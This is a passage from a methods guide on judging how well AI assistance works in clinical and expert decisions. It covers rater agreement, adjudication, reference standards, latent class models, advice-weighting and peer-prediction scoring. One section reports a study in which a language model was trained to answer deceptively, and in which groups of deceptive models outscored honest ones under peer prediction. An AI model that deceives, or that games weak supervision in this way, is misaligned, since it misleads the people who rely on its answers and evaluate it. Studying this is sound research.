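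Kappa can be hard to interpret when nearly all cases get the same rating. Suppose two raters each flag two of 100 plans as dangerous, but not the same two. They agree on 96 plans, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because raters who flag so few plans would agree about that often by chance. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, where two kidney specialists checked AI answers for unsupported recommendations. The specialists agreed on 66 of 68 judgements, but unsupported recommendations were so rare that kappa meant little. Reporting the counts as well as kappa avoids this confusion.

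### What averaging can and can't fix

When raters score work on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work.

Suppose that differences in the work contribute a variance of 4, differences in raters' strictness contribute 1, and other noise contributes 5. The intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 1 + 5) = 0.40. If two raters score each piece and the researchers average the scores, the variance from strictness and noise halves from 6 to 3. The reliability of the average is then 4 / 7 = 0.57. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters k, where r is the reliability of one:

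reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.40, three raters give 0.67, five give 0.77 and ten give 0.87, so each extra rater adds less than the last.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, reported a reliability of 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two, as the formula predicts.

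The formula assumes that raters make unrelated errors. If they all overrate confident writing, averaging their scores makes the biased result look more precise. One very bad rater can also distort an average. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, using X-rays from a drug trial in inflammatory arthritis of the spine. Radiologists had scored the damage on a scale from 0 to 72, with an average of about 10. When Chen and colleagues replaced one of the two human readers with software that guessed at random, the average rose to 18.9. They avoided this bias by using the software only to decide whether a scan needed a second human reader, and leaving its score out of the average.

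### Turning several opinions into one verdict

Averaging the raters' answers makes little sense when the question is whether a treatment failed or a plan contains a serious error. Researchers then need a procedure for settling disagreements.

Taking a **majority vote** is simple, but it hides minority views. In Stinard's study, the search system raised the share of correct answers by 24 percentage points according to the majority vote. Stinard's own ratings showed a gain of 36 points, the senior physician's 30 and the resident's only 2. The resident's ratings are too few to rule out a gain of about 20 points, but anyone who saw only the majority result would not know that one rater found almost no difference.

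Stinard also reported a result without the author's ratings, counting an answer as correct only if both outside physicians accepted it. Correct answers rose from 12 of 50 to 23 of 50, a gain of 22 points (interval 5 to 32). Under a more lenient rule that requires only one acceptance, the published counts give a rise from 32 to 37, or 10 points. Both rules are defensible, so researchers should choose one before they see the ratings. Stinard made the result without the author's ratings the main endpoint only afterwards, when outside reviewers objected to the author's role. Excluding the author was sensible, but using the stricter rule may have doubled the apparent gain.

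A third reader can settle disagreements by reading only the disputed cases. Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 cases, and each independently gets 10% of them wrong. They will disagree on about 180 cases, and a third reader with the same error rate will get about 18 of those wrong. The first two readers will both be wrong on about 10 other cases, which brings the total to about 28 errors. Having the third reader vote on every case would produce the same number of errors but add about 820 cases to read.

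When a third reader sees only the disagreements, nobody checks the cases on which the first two readers agree. If those two trained together and share a misconception that affects 50 cases, the third reader will never see those 50. Researchers can reduce this risk by adding a random sample of agreed cases to the third reader's set, without revealing which ones they are.

The spinal X-ray trials used a version of this procedure for scores. Two radiologists independently scored 24 corners of the vertebrae from 0 to 3, and the 5% of cases with the largest gaps between their totals went to adjudication. A fixed share makes the number of adjudications predictable, but it ignores how serious the gaps are. If the readers often disagree badly, some large gaps will fall outside the 5%. In one of the trials, more than 90% of patients had a score of zero, so even a small gap could have been among the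 largest. Comparing totals can also miss a disagreement, because two readers can reach the same total by marking damage in different places. When Chen and colleagues simulated double reading under their own rule, 49% of patients needed arbitration, almost ten times the 5% share in the X-ray trials.

In a trial of AI assistance, the same rule for handling disagreement should apply to assisted and unassisted work. Even then, the third reader can bias the result. If the AI makes unusual suggestions that lead raters to disagree more often about assisted plans, more of those plans will go to the third reader. A third reader who is stricter than the others would then lower the scores of assisted work more than those of unassisted work.

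Raters can discuss a case until they reach consensus. This helps when one of them has missed a fact, such as a drug allergy on the second page of the notes. But junior raters may defer to senior ones, and the final verdict will still look unanimous. If each rater records a private judgement first, as in the Kenyan clinic trial, researchers can report how often raters changed their minds and whose view prevailed.

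In a long trial with many hospitals, a small standing endpoint committee can judge every possible heart attack or treatment failure by the same written definition. This prevents each hospital from applying its own standard, but if the committee misreads the definition, it will repeat the mistake throughout the trial. The committee also usually judges only the events that hospitals send it. If an AI assistant prompts doctors to record complications more fully, the committee will receive more events from the assisted group even if those patients are no sicker.

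Whatever the procedure, adjudicators should not see the AI's answer, or its mistakes may become part of the reference standard.

### When everyone agrees on a doubtful rule

High agreement shows that raters apply a rule in the same way, not that the rule is right. For example, Yeh and colleagues gave four language models 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease and asked which protective drugs were missing from their treatment. One investigator designed the rules, used another AI model to write the cases, and was also the main rater. A second specialist, who could see the investigator's list of missing drugs, classified the models' answers to 20 cases. The two raters agreed on all 88 judgements about whether a model had found a missing drug (kappa = 1.000). Yeh and colleagues write that this "does not validate the rubric itself".

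One debatable rule counted a common type of blood-pressure drug as missing even when the patient's kidneys had almost stopped working, although the international guideline recommends starting it only in less advanced kidney disease. The rule affected 20 of the 105 missing drugs. The table shows the share that each model found, with and without those 20.

| Model | With the disputed rule | Without it |
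|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 96.5% |

Most of the difference between the models came from the disputed cases. Whenever a model did not recommend the drug in one of these cases, it gave a reason, such as that the patient was already on dialysis. Two raters following the rule would agree that the model was wrong, even if many kidney specialists would have made the same choice as the model. This problem would show up if a second expert wrote a rubric without seeing the first, but not if more people applied the first rubric.

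### When the reference standard decides the result

Choosing a different standard can also change whether AI assistance appears to help. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. The scorers marked about six hours of recordings alone, then revised their marks with an AI's suggestions.

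Kraft and colleagues used two reference standards. The first was the marks experts had made in routine care, with one expert per patient. The AI had trained on marks from the same clinical collection. The second was a consensus of these marks and the eight participants' unaided marks, weighted toward people who seemed more reliable. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when scorers find more of the real events and add fewer false ones.

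| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical marks | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Expert consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The improvement against the clinical standard was statistically significant (P = 0.012), but there was no sign of improvement against the consensus (P = 0.92). The clinical standard contained 160 arousals and the consensus only 76, which helps explain the difference. With the AI's help, the average scorer went from about 107 marks to 154, and many of the extra marks matched the clinical standard but counted as false alarms under the consensus.

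Both standards are biased. The clinical one favours the AI, which had learned to mark recordings in that style, a problem the knee X-ray study also had. The consensus favours unaided work, because each scorer's unaided marks helped to create it. Kraft and colleagues could have avoided the second bias by comparing each scorer with a consensus of everyone else. They had named the clinical standard as the main one in advance, so they didn't choose it to get a good result. Still, the safest conclusion is that the AI made people score more like the clinic that supplied its training data. The experts' own scoring offered little alternative, because they agreed so little. Kappa among the unaided scorers and the clinical marks was only about 0.1, although this leaves out the long stretches in which everyone agreed that nothing had happened.

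A more expert standard can change the result of a large trial too. *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a trial in which Zehua Dong and colleagues randomly assigned 29,514 patients at 24 Chinese hospitals to a stomach examination with or without AI. According to the hospitals' own pathologists, doctors found neoplasms (growths that are cancerous or may become so) in 4.06% of patients with AI and 3.57% without it. After expert pathologists reviewed the diagnoses centrally, the figures fell to 1.42% and 1.25%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts reclassified 84% of the low-grade growths and 14% of the high-grade ones as benign, but changed only 0.72% of the benign diagnoses to neoplasms.

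The review reduced the AI's apparent benefit by about two-thirds, from 4.9 extra neoplasms per 1,000 patients to 1.7. But the AI group's rate was about 14% higher than the other group's both before and after the review. The review left far fewer confirmed neoplasms, so a difference of that size could no longer be distinguished from chance. This doesn't show that the AI had no benefit, but the original pathology reports would have made the evidence for it look stronger than it was.

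### Keeping the disagreement in the results

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, recommend reporting results separately for cases with different levels of expert agreement. If three of five experts choose an answer, another expert like them has about a 60% chance of matching the majority, and a coin toss has a 50% chance. If nine in ten experts agree, the expert's chance rises to about 90%, while the coin toss stays at 50%. Contested cases therefore do little to distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing, and they make assistance look less useful. An AI that turned a guesser into an expert would raise their score by about 10 percentage points on the first kind of case and 40 on the second.

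Elangovan and colleagues compared AI models with radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the standard. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists had an overall F1 score of 0.68 and Google's Gemini 3 had 0.66, but the radiologists led by 0.35 on the X-rays where all five experts agreed.

They also argue that when two experts disagree and a third decides, the third opinion is one more vote and does not make the answer certain. Studies usually record such a verdict as if all three had agreed.

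Another way to keep the disagreement is to give partial credit. Suppose three of five experts would order a biopsy for a patient and two would wait. Under majority vote, a biopsy earns 1 point and waiting earns 0. With partial credit, they earn 0.6 and 0.4. If an AI persuades readers to switch from waiting to a biopsy in 10 of 100 such cases, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points under majority vote but by only 2 with partial credit. The smaller figure better reflects how narrowly the experts favored a biopsy.

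These methods have problems. The cases experts agree on may be the ones where doctors least need help. Splitting the results also leaves small groups. For pneumonia, for example, only 22 X-rays divided the experts three to two. For treatment plans, a split vote may mean that both plans are fine. Researchers can find out by asking experts which plans they would accept as well as which they would choose. If all five would accept either plan, the AI should get no credit for moving doctors from one to the other.

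### Leaving out one rater at a time

When only a few people rate the work, researchers should check whether the result depends on one of them by repeating the analysis with each rater left out in turn. Li and colleagues did this in a study that compared 17 audiologists with an AI system working alone in simulated consultations about hearing problems. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts, two per transcript, without knowing which came from the AI. The AI scored an average of 1.35 points higher on a five-point scale. When Li and colleagues left out one rater at a time, the AI's lead ranged from 1.10 to 1.60 points, so no single rater accounted for it.

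One rater did affect a second finding, that the AI's lead was larger in Chinese cases (1.75 points) than in English ones (0.91). This rater scored only Chinese consultations and gave the AI a lead of 2.34 points. Without that rater, the lead in Chinese cases fell to about 1.3, and the gap between the languages roughly halved. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this rater was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or noticed faults in Chinese that the others missed. Having the same raters score both languages would have helped to separate the two explanations.

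Leaving out some raters' scores cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share. Li and colleagues developed the AI by scoring its practice consultations on the same 21-item rubric that the raters later used, and turning the feedback into rules for it to follow. One rule was to check that the patient had understood, which the rubric rewards. The raters may all have been right that the AI met the rubric better, but some of its lead could come from having been developed with that rubric. Having raters use a different rubric, or choose the consultation they would want for a patient, could show how much of the lead remains.

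## Can accuracy be estimated without any reference answer?

A reference standard made by experts contains any mistake they all share. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, treated the true answer as unknown and used how often the tests agree to estimate how often each one errs. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because each case belongs to a class, such as diseased or healthy, that nobody observes directly.

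Two people who answer yes-or-no questions separately will agree often if both are usually right, but only half the time if one is guessing. How often they agree is therefore some evidence of their accuracy, even when nobody knows the answers.

### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question about many cases. A judge is anything that gives an answer, such as a doctor, a laboratory test or a program. Each judge has one accuracy, p, which is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. Their errors are conditionally independent, which means that for cases with the same true answer, an error by one judge makes an error by another neither more nor less likely.

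Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of cases on which judges 1 and 2 agree is:

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rearranged as:

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a − 1

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a judge's skill. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. In the equation, the product of two judges' skills equals 2a − 1, which researchers can calculate from the answers alone.

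| Judges | Share of cases on which they agree | Product of their skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of judge 1's skill: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1's skill is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.90. Judge 2's skill is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and judge 3's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same solution for three computer programs in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

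But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If judge 1's skill is −0.8, the accuracies are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the judges agree as often as before, so researchers have to assume that the judges do better than chance. That is usually safe for doctors, but it could fail on a set of cases chosen because most people get them wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a latent class model to language models, chooses whichever solution fits the majority vote better, which is the wrong solution if the majority is usually wrong.

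Estimates made without reference answers are also less precise. With 200 cases, the margin of error for judge 1's accuracy would be about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 if researchers could check each answer. Matching the smaller margin would take about seven times as many cases.

### Judges who make two kinds of mistake

Most judges are more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. A cautious doctor may catch nearly every tumour but raise many false alarms, so a realistic model needs both a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. With three judges, the model has seven unknowns: two for each judge and the share of patients who have the disease. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

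Two judges supply only three numbers per group of patients, too few to estimate their four error rates. Hui and Walter therefore used two groups with different disease rates. Together the groups supply six numbers, which are used to estimate the four error rates and the two disease rates. They demonstrated the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

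| Result | School district | Tuberculosis hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Using the model, Hui and Walter estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of people with tuberculosis and Tine missed 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the school group and 72% of the hospital group had the disease. They could check the miss rates because the hospital study had also included both tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine 3.3%, close to the estimates. They could not use these patients to check the false alarm rates, because all of them had tuberculosis.

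Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obvious for two skin tests, since a patient who reacts weakly to one may also react weakly to the other. The method also requires each test to have the same accuracy in both groups, as *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* points out. That could be a problem in a study of AI assistance that compares a specialist hospital with a local clinic, because the hospital's cases may be harder as well as more often positive.

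These studies can also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on planning a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, calculates that a trial with 50,000 samples could estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. Under similar conditions, a study with eight pathologists and a few hundred slides would be much less precise.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for patient records that also handles questions with more than two possible answers. The calculation goes in rounds:

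1. Start with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each judge with the provisional answers to estimate how often that judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

This gives better judges more influence. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and the three judges from the earlier example disagree on a case, with judge 1 saying yes and the other two saying no. The evidence for yes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and the evidence for no is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. A majority vote would record a no, but under the model the two answers are almost equally likely. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives a quicker calculation for yes-or-no questions, based on how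 the judges' answers vary together.

### What happens when two judges use the same AI

Suppose judges 1 and 2 now use the same AI assistant, which corrects some of each judge's mistakes but introduces as many new ones. Their accuracies are still 0.90 and 0.80, but they make many of the same mistakes. Both are wrong on 85 of every 1,000 cases, up from 20, and their agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.87. Judge 3 works without the assistant and agrees with each of them as often as before.

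The product of the first two judges' skills now appears to be 2 × 0.87 − 1 = 0.74. The square of judge 1's skill becomes 0.74 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.987, and the remaining steps are the same as before.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate before the AI | Estimate with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assisted) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.997 |
| 2 (assisted) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 (unassisted) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

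A researcher who trusted these figures would credit the assistant with gains of 10 and 7 percentage points, although neither judge improved. Judge 3 would seem to have got worse despite doing nothing differently. The three agreement rates don't reveal the mistake, because three equations with three unknowns can fit them exactly. If judges 1 and 2 had agreed on 88% of cases instead of 87%, the mistake would have been obvious, because judge 1's estimated accuracy would have been above 100%.

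The bias can also go the other way. If judges 1 and 2 are unassisted doctors who trained together and judge 3 uses the AI, the errors that judges 1 and 2 share make the AI look less helpful than it is.

Language models are a real example of judges that share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard for each of 1,000 pairs was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the same kind of formula that applies to patients in one clinic, the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer for 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%.

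Dawid and Skene's method did not help on the first set of questions. It matched the human majority on 70.7% of pairs, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote of the models. On the second set, it did slightly better than the vote, 89.5% against 88.7%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first set and 96% on the second.

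Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share more or fewer mistakes.

### Allowing for shared errors

Researchers can add shared errors to the model, but then they have more unknowns than equations. If any of N judges might share errors, Platanios and colleagues count 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each judge and one for each group of judges who might all be wrong together. The agreement rates supply only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations, which is N too few, so adding judges increases the shortfall. Three judges leave 7 unknowns and 4 equations, while four leave 15 unknowns and 11 equations.

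Platanios and colleagues choose the solution that fits the agreement rates and keeps errors as independent as possible. On two real data sets, this gave accuracies within a few percentage points of the truth. But it would give the same wrong answer as before in the example with the shared assistant. Accuracies of 0.997, 0.87 and 0.66 fit the agreement rates with no shared errors, so the method would select them over the true ones.

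If researchers know that only judges 1 and 2 share an assistant, they need one more fact to work out each judge's skill. Suppose they test judge 3 on cases with known answers and find an accuracy of 0.70, or a skill of 0.4. Judge 1's skill is then 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 and judge 2's is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, which are the true values. Any agreement between judges 1 and 2 that these skills don't explain must come from shared errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a similar remedy for language models that score answers. People label a small set of cases, and researchers use these to estimate the model's error rates and correct its scores.

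A fourth judge who works without the assistant would also solve the problem, if this judge's errors are independent of everyone else's. Researchers could then estimate the accuracy of judges 1 and 2 from how often each agrees with judges 3 and 4, without using the agreement between the two assisted judges.

Bayesian models let researchers include what they already believe, for example that an unassisted reader is probably right 75% to 85% of the time. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* notes that such models can also allow for dependence between tests. The results then come partly from the assumptions, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a pig disease, warns that estimates depend on the choice of model. If the AI appears to help under one plausible model but not under another, the data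 aren't enough to tell whether it helps.

A better approach is to choose judges that are unlikely to make the same errors. Platanios and colleagues describe programs that sort phrases into categories. One uses the spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" may be a city, while another uses the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". A study could similarly combine a laboratory test, a telephone call to the patient and the clinic's notes to find out whether a treatment failed. Some patients may still be hard to classify by any of these methods.

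All these models assume that each case has one right answer, which suits a question such as whether a patient had pneumonia. If three of four treatment plans are acceptable, the hidden "truth" that the model estimates may only be the plan most doctors in the study favour. And if raters all like polished writing, the model may sort the work into polished and unpolished rather than good and bad.

### Can an assisted reader replace an unassisted one?

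Sometimes researchers only need to know whether the AI makes a reader's decisions diverge from colleagues' decisions. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski helped develop an interchangeability test for this. In *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021) explain that researchers first measure how often readers agree when all of them use the current method, and then how often a reader using the new method agrees with readers using the current one. The new method passes if agreement falls by less than a margin set in advance.

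Suppose unassisted readers agree with one another on 80% of cases, while an assisted reader agrees with unassisted readers on 78%, a drop of 2 percentage points. If the margin is 5 points and the confidence interval for the drop runs from −1 to 4, the assistant passes. If the interval runs from −2 to 6, the assistant doesn't pass, because the study can't rule out a drop larger than the margin.

This approach accounts for the disagreement among experts that occurs even without AI. Researchers who looked only at the 78% might blame the assistant for this disagreement. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* used the test to see whether radiologists could interpret back scans with fewer images. It counted two readers as agreeing only if they put a finding in exactly the same category, and calculated the confidence interval by resampling the study's patients 1,000 times.

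The choice of margin is a judgement. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compared two X-ray views of children's hips, the researchers agreed among themselves on a margin of 3 degrees. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* calculated the index for AI software and three human readers, but it tested the software as a replacement for a reader, not as an assistant.

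Omoumi and Obuchowski also ask researchers to look at the kinds of disagreement, because disagreements that occur at the same rate can have different consequences for the patient. For example, two unassisted readers might differ over whether damage is mild or moderate, while an assisted reader might call the same damage severe.

A pass shows that the assistant does little harm to consistency, but not that it improves decisions. An AI can even fail the test by correcting mistakes that people share. Suppose unassisted readers all make the same mistake on 100 of 1,000 cases. On the other 900, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them will agree on the 100 cases they all get wrong and on 738 of the rest, or 83.8% of all cases. If an AI corrects the shared mistake and changes nothing else, the assisted reader's accuracy rises from 81% to 91%, but agreement with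 unassisted readers falls from 83.8% to 73.8%, so the AI fails a test with a 5-point margin.

An AI can also increase an unusually good reader's agreement with colleagues by leading that reader to adopt a mistake the colleagues share. Interchangeability is therefore best suited to an assistant meant to save time, where unchanged decisions would count as a success.

### Scoring answers by what others say

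Any measure based on agreement puts an expert with a correct minority view at a disadvantage. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a score that removes this bias. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. High scores go to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is:

log(actual share / predicted share)

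The predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 100 cardiologists decide whether to operate now or wait. Thirty would wait, but the typical prediction was that only 15% would. Waiting scores log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69, while operating scores log(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19, even though most of the cardiologists chose it. (The full method also gives people points for accurate predictions.)

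The score encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A cardiologist who would wait therefore expects waiting to be a more common answer than respondents predict on average. Prelec proved that honest answers give the best expected score, even for people who know they are in the minority. The proof assumes that everyone else answers honestly and reasons consistently about the others.

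Honest people can still be wrong. But an answer that is more common than people expected is sometimes a sign of knowledge, because experts who recognize a popular mistake often know that others still make it, while the people making it don't know there is an alternative. *Bayesian truth serum*, a page from an MIT laboratory that works on the method, lists medical diagnosis among the method's applications.

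A shared AI assistant can produce the same pattern even when its users lack the knowledge. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors use an assistant and order the unnecessary scan it recommends, while the typical prediction is that 10% of doctors will order one. Ordering the scan scores log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39, and not ordering it scores −0.41. The assistant's mistake gets the higher score because more doctors ordered the scan than predicted.

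Peer prediction is a related method that scores an answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it is shown another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so an answer that quadruples the estimated probability scores log 4 = 1.39. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but people who don't understand it can't guess the right answer.

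Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions with known answers, using those answers only to check the results. They trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model was about sixty times smaller than the model it helped train.

The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in scientific subjects because the participants start from more similar beliefs. If so, it may work poorly for treatment plans and peer reviews, where experts often disagree about what makes a good answer.

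The choice of expert also matters. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with one small expert and −0.16 with a larger one. Qiu and colleagues advise researchers to try several experts on tasks with known answers and keep the best, so even this method works better when some answers are known.

The scoring can still reward errors that participants share. In one experiment with four participants, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. With a smaller expert, honest models mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The mathematical guarantee covers only a participant who deceives alone. Readers who use the same assistant could unintentionally give the same misleading answers and score well, because each one's mistake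 helps to predict the others'. Researchers could try scoring assisted readers only by how well their answers predict those of unassisted readers, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

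## How can a changed decision be used as evidence?

Researchers can test whether AI advice changes a decision without having a correct answer to check against. They can record what a person decides before and after seeing the advice, or compare the decisions of randomly assigned groups. This is a stricter test than asking people what they think of the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give to charity with advice from a language model, advice from another person or no advice. They judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

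The number of changes also limits how many decisions an assistant can improve. If it changes 5 of every 100 treatment plans, it can improve treatment for at most 5 of those 100 patients.

### Measuring a change

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that changed, but researchers should also report the direction of the changes. Suppose that, of 100 doctors, 10 decide to order a biopsy because of an AI assistant's advice and another 10 decide to cancel one. Twenty decisions have changed, but the number of biopsies is the same. A trial that compared only the total number of biopsies in assisted and unassisted groups would not detect these changes.

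When a decision rests on a number, researchers can count the changes that cross a threshold at which doctors would act differently, since those changes matter more. For example, 35% is the threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, so correcting a heart measurement from 37% to 33% could change the treatment, while correcting one from 65% to 58% probably wouldn't.

Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with the weight of advice:

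weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. With a neutral description, they moved further on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with a definite answer.

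The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the initial estimate, because it divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, left out such answers, which were about 2% of the total. If an AI usually agrees with doctors, leaving them out would exclude most cases, and the weight would describe only the disagreements.

An average weight can also hide how people used the advice. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3, even though they never chose an answer between their own and the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends showing the whole distribution of weights. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separates how often people changed their answer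 from how far they moved when they did.

The measured weight people put on advice also depends on how it is calculated, so readers need to know which method a study used. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on the same AI's advice was 0.38 when the researchers averaged it for each person and then across people, but 0.65 when they fitted one line to all the forecasts. The second method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the initial forecast.

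### Why a change may not be an improvement

Suppose the true answer in the example above is 58. Moving from 40 to 50 cuts the error from 18 to 8. If the true answer is 42, the same move raises the error from 2 to 8. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but the move helps only if the true answer is above 45, the midpoint between the initial and final estimates.

Averaging two estimates usually helps if they are about equally good and their errors are unrelated. But Bailey and colleagues warn that people can lose this benefit by giving too much weight to inaccurate advice that they believe is good. Giving advice a lot of weight is therefore desirable only if the advice is good, and the weight doesn't measure that. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers had to measure accuracy separately to find that the final forecasts were better on average.

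The other measures also can't show whether a change was an improvement. More biopsies may mean more cancers found or more needless procedures, and a change that crosses a treatment threshold can be for the worse. Everett and colleagues could tell that the AI's advice had improved more answers than it had made worse only because raters had scored the answers given before and after the advice.

### Correcting a first tracing of the heart

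The heart-ultrasound trial by He and colleagues is a useful example of how to study changed decisions, although its AI was image software rather than a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each of 3,495 stored scans to be traced first by the software, which had been trained on scans from a different hospital, or by one of 25 sonographers. One of ten cardiologists then reviewed the scan with its tracing, without being told whether the software or a sonographer had made it, and corrected the tracing as needed.

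In this design, a change counts against the AI because it means the cardiologist found fault with the first tracing. The main endpoint was the share of scans on which the cardiologist changed the figure by more than 5 percentage points.

| | AI traced first | Sonographer traced first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Changed by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Crossed the 35% treatment threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
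| Average change from first tracing | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |

The difference in large corrections was about 10 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 13). The threshold result is more closely related to treatment decisions, but it is based on 22 scans in one group and 54 in the other, and the researchers chose to analyse it after the trial. The cardiologists also took less time with the software's tracings, a median of 54 seconds instead of 64.

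Fewer corrections could mean that the software's tracings were better, or that cardiologists deferred to the software and let its mistakes stand. The trial's design addresses this objection in two ways.

One method is blinding, since cardiologists can't defer to the software on principle if they don't know which tracings it produced. The cardiologists guessed the source only slightly better than chance. The published figures also imply that they changed tracings by an average of 3.7 points whether they attributed them to software or to a person. This match is weak evidence, because they guessed after making their corrections, and a large correction may have influenced the guess. Blinding also can't rule out that the software's outlines looked more convincing. The software's advantage was largest on scans where the cardiologists were unsure of the source.

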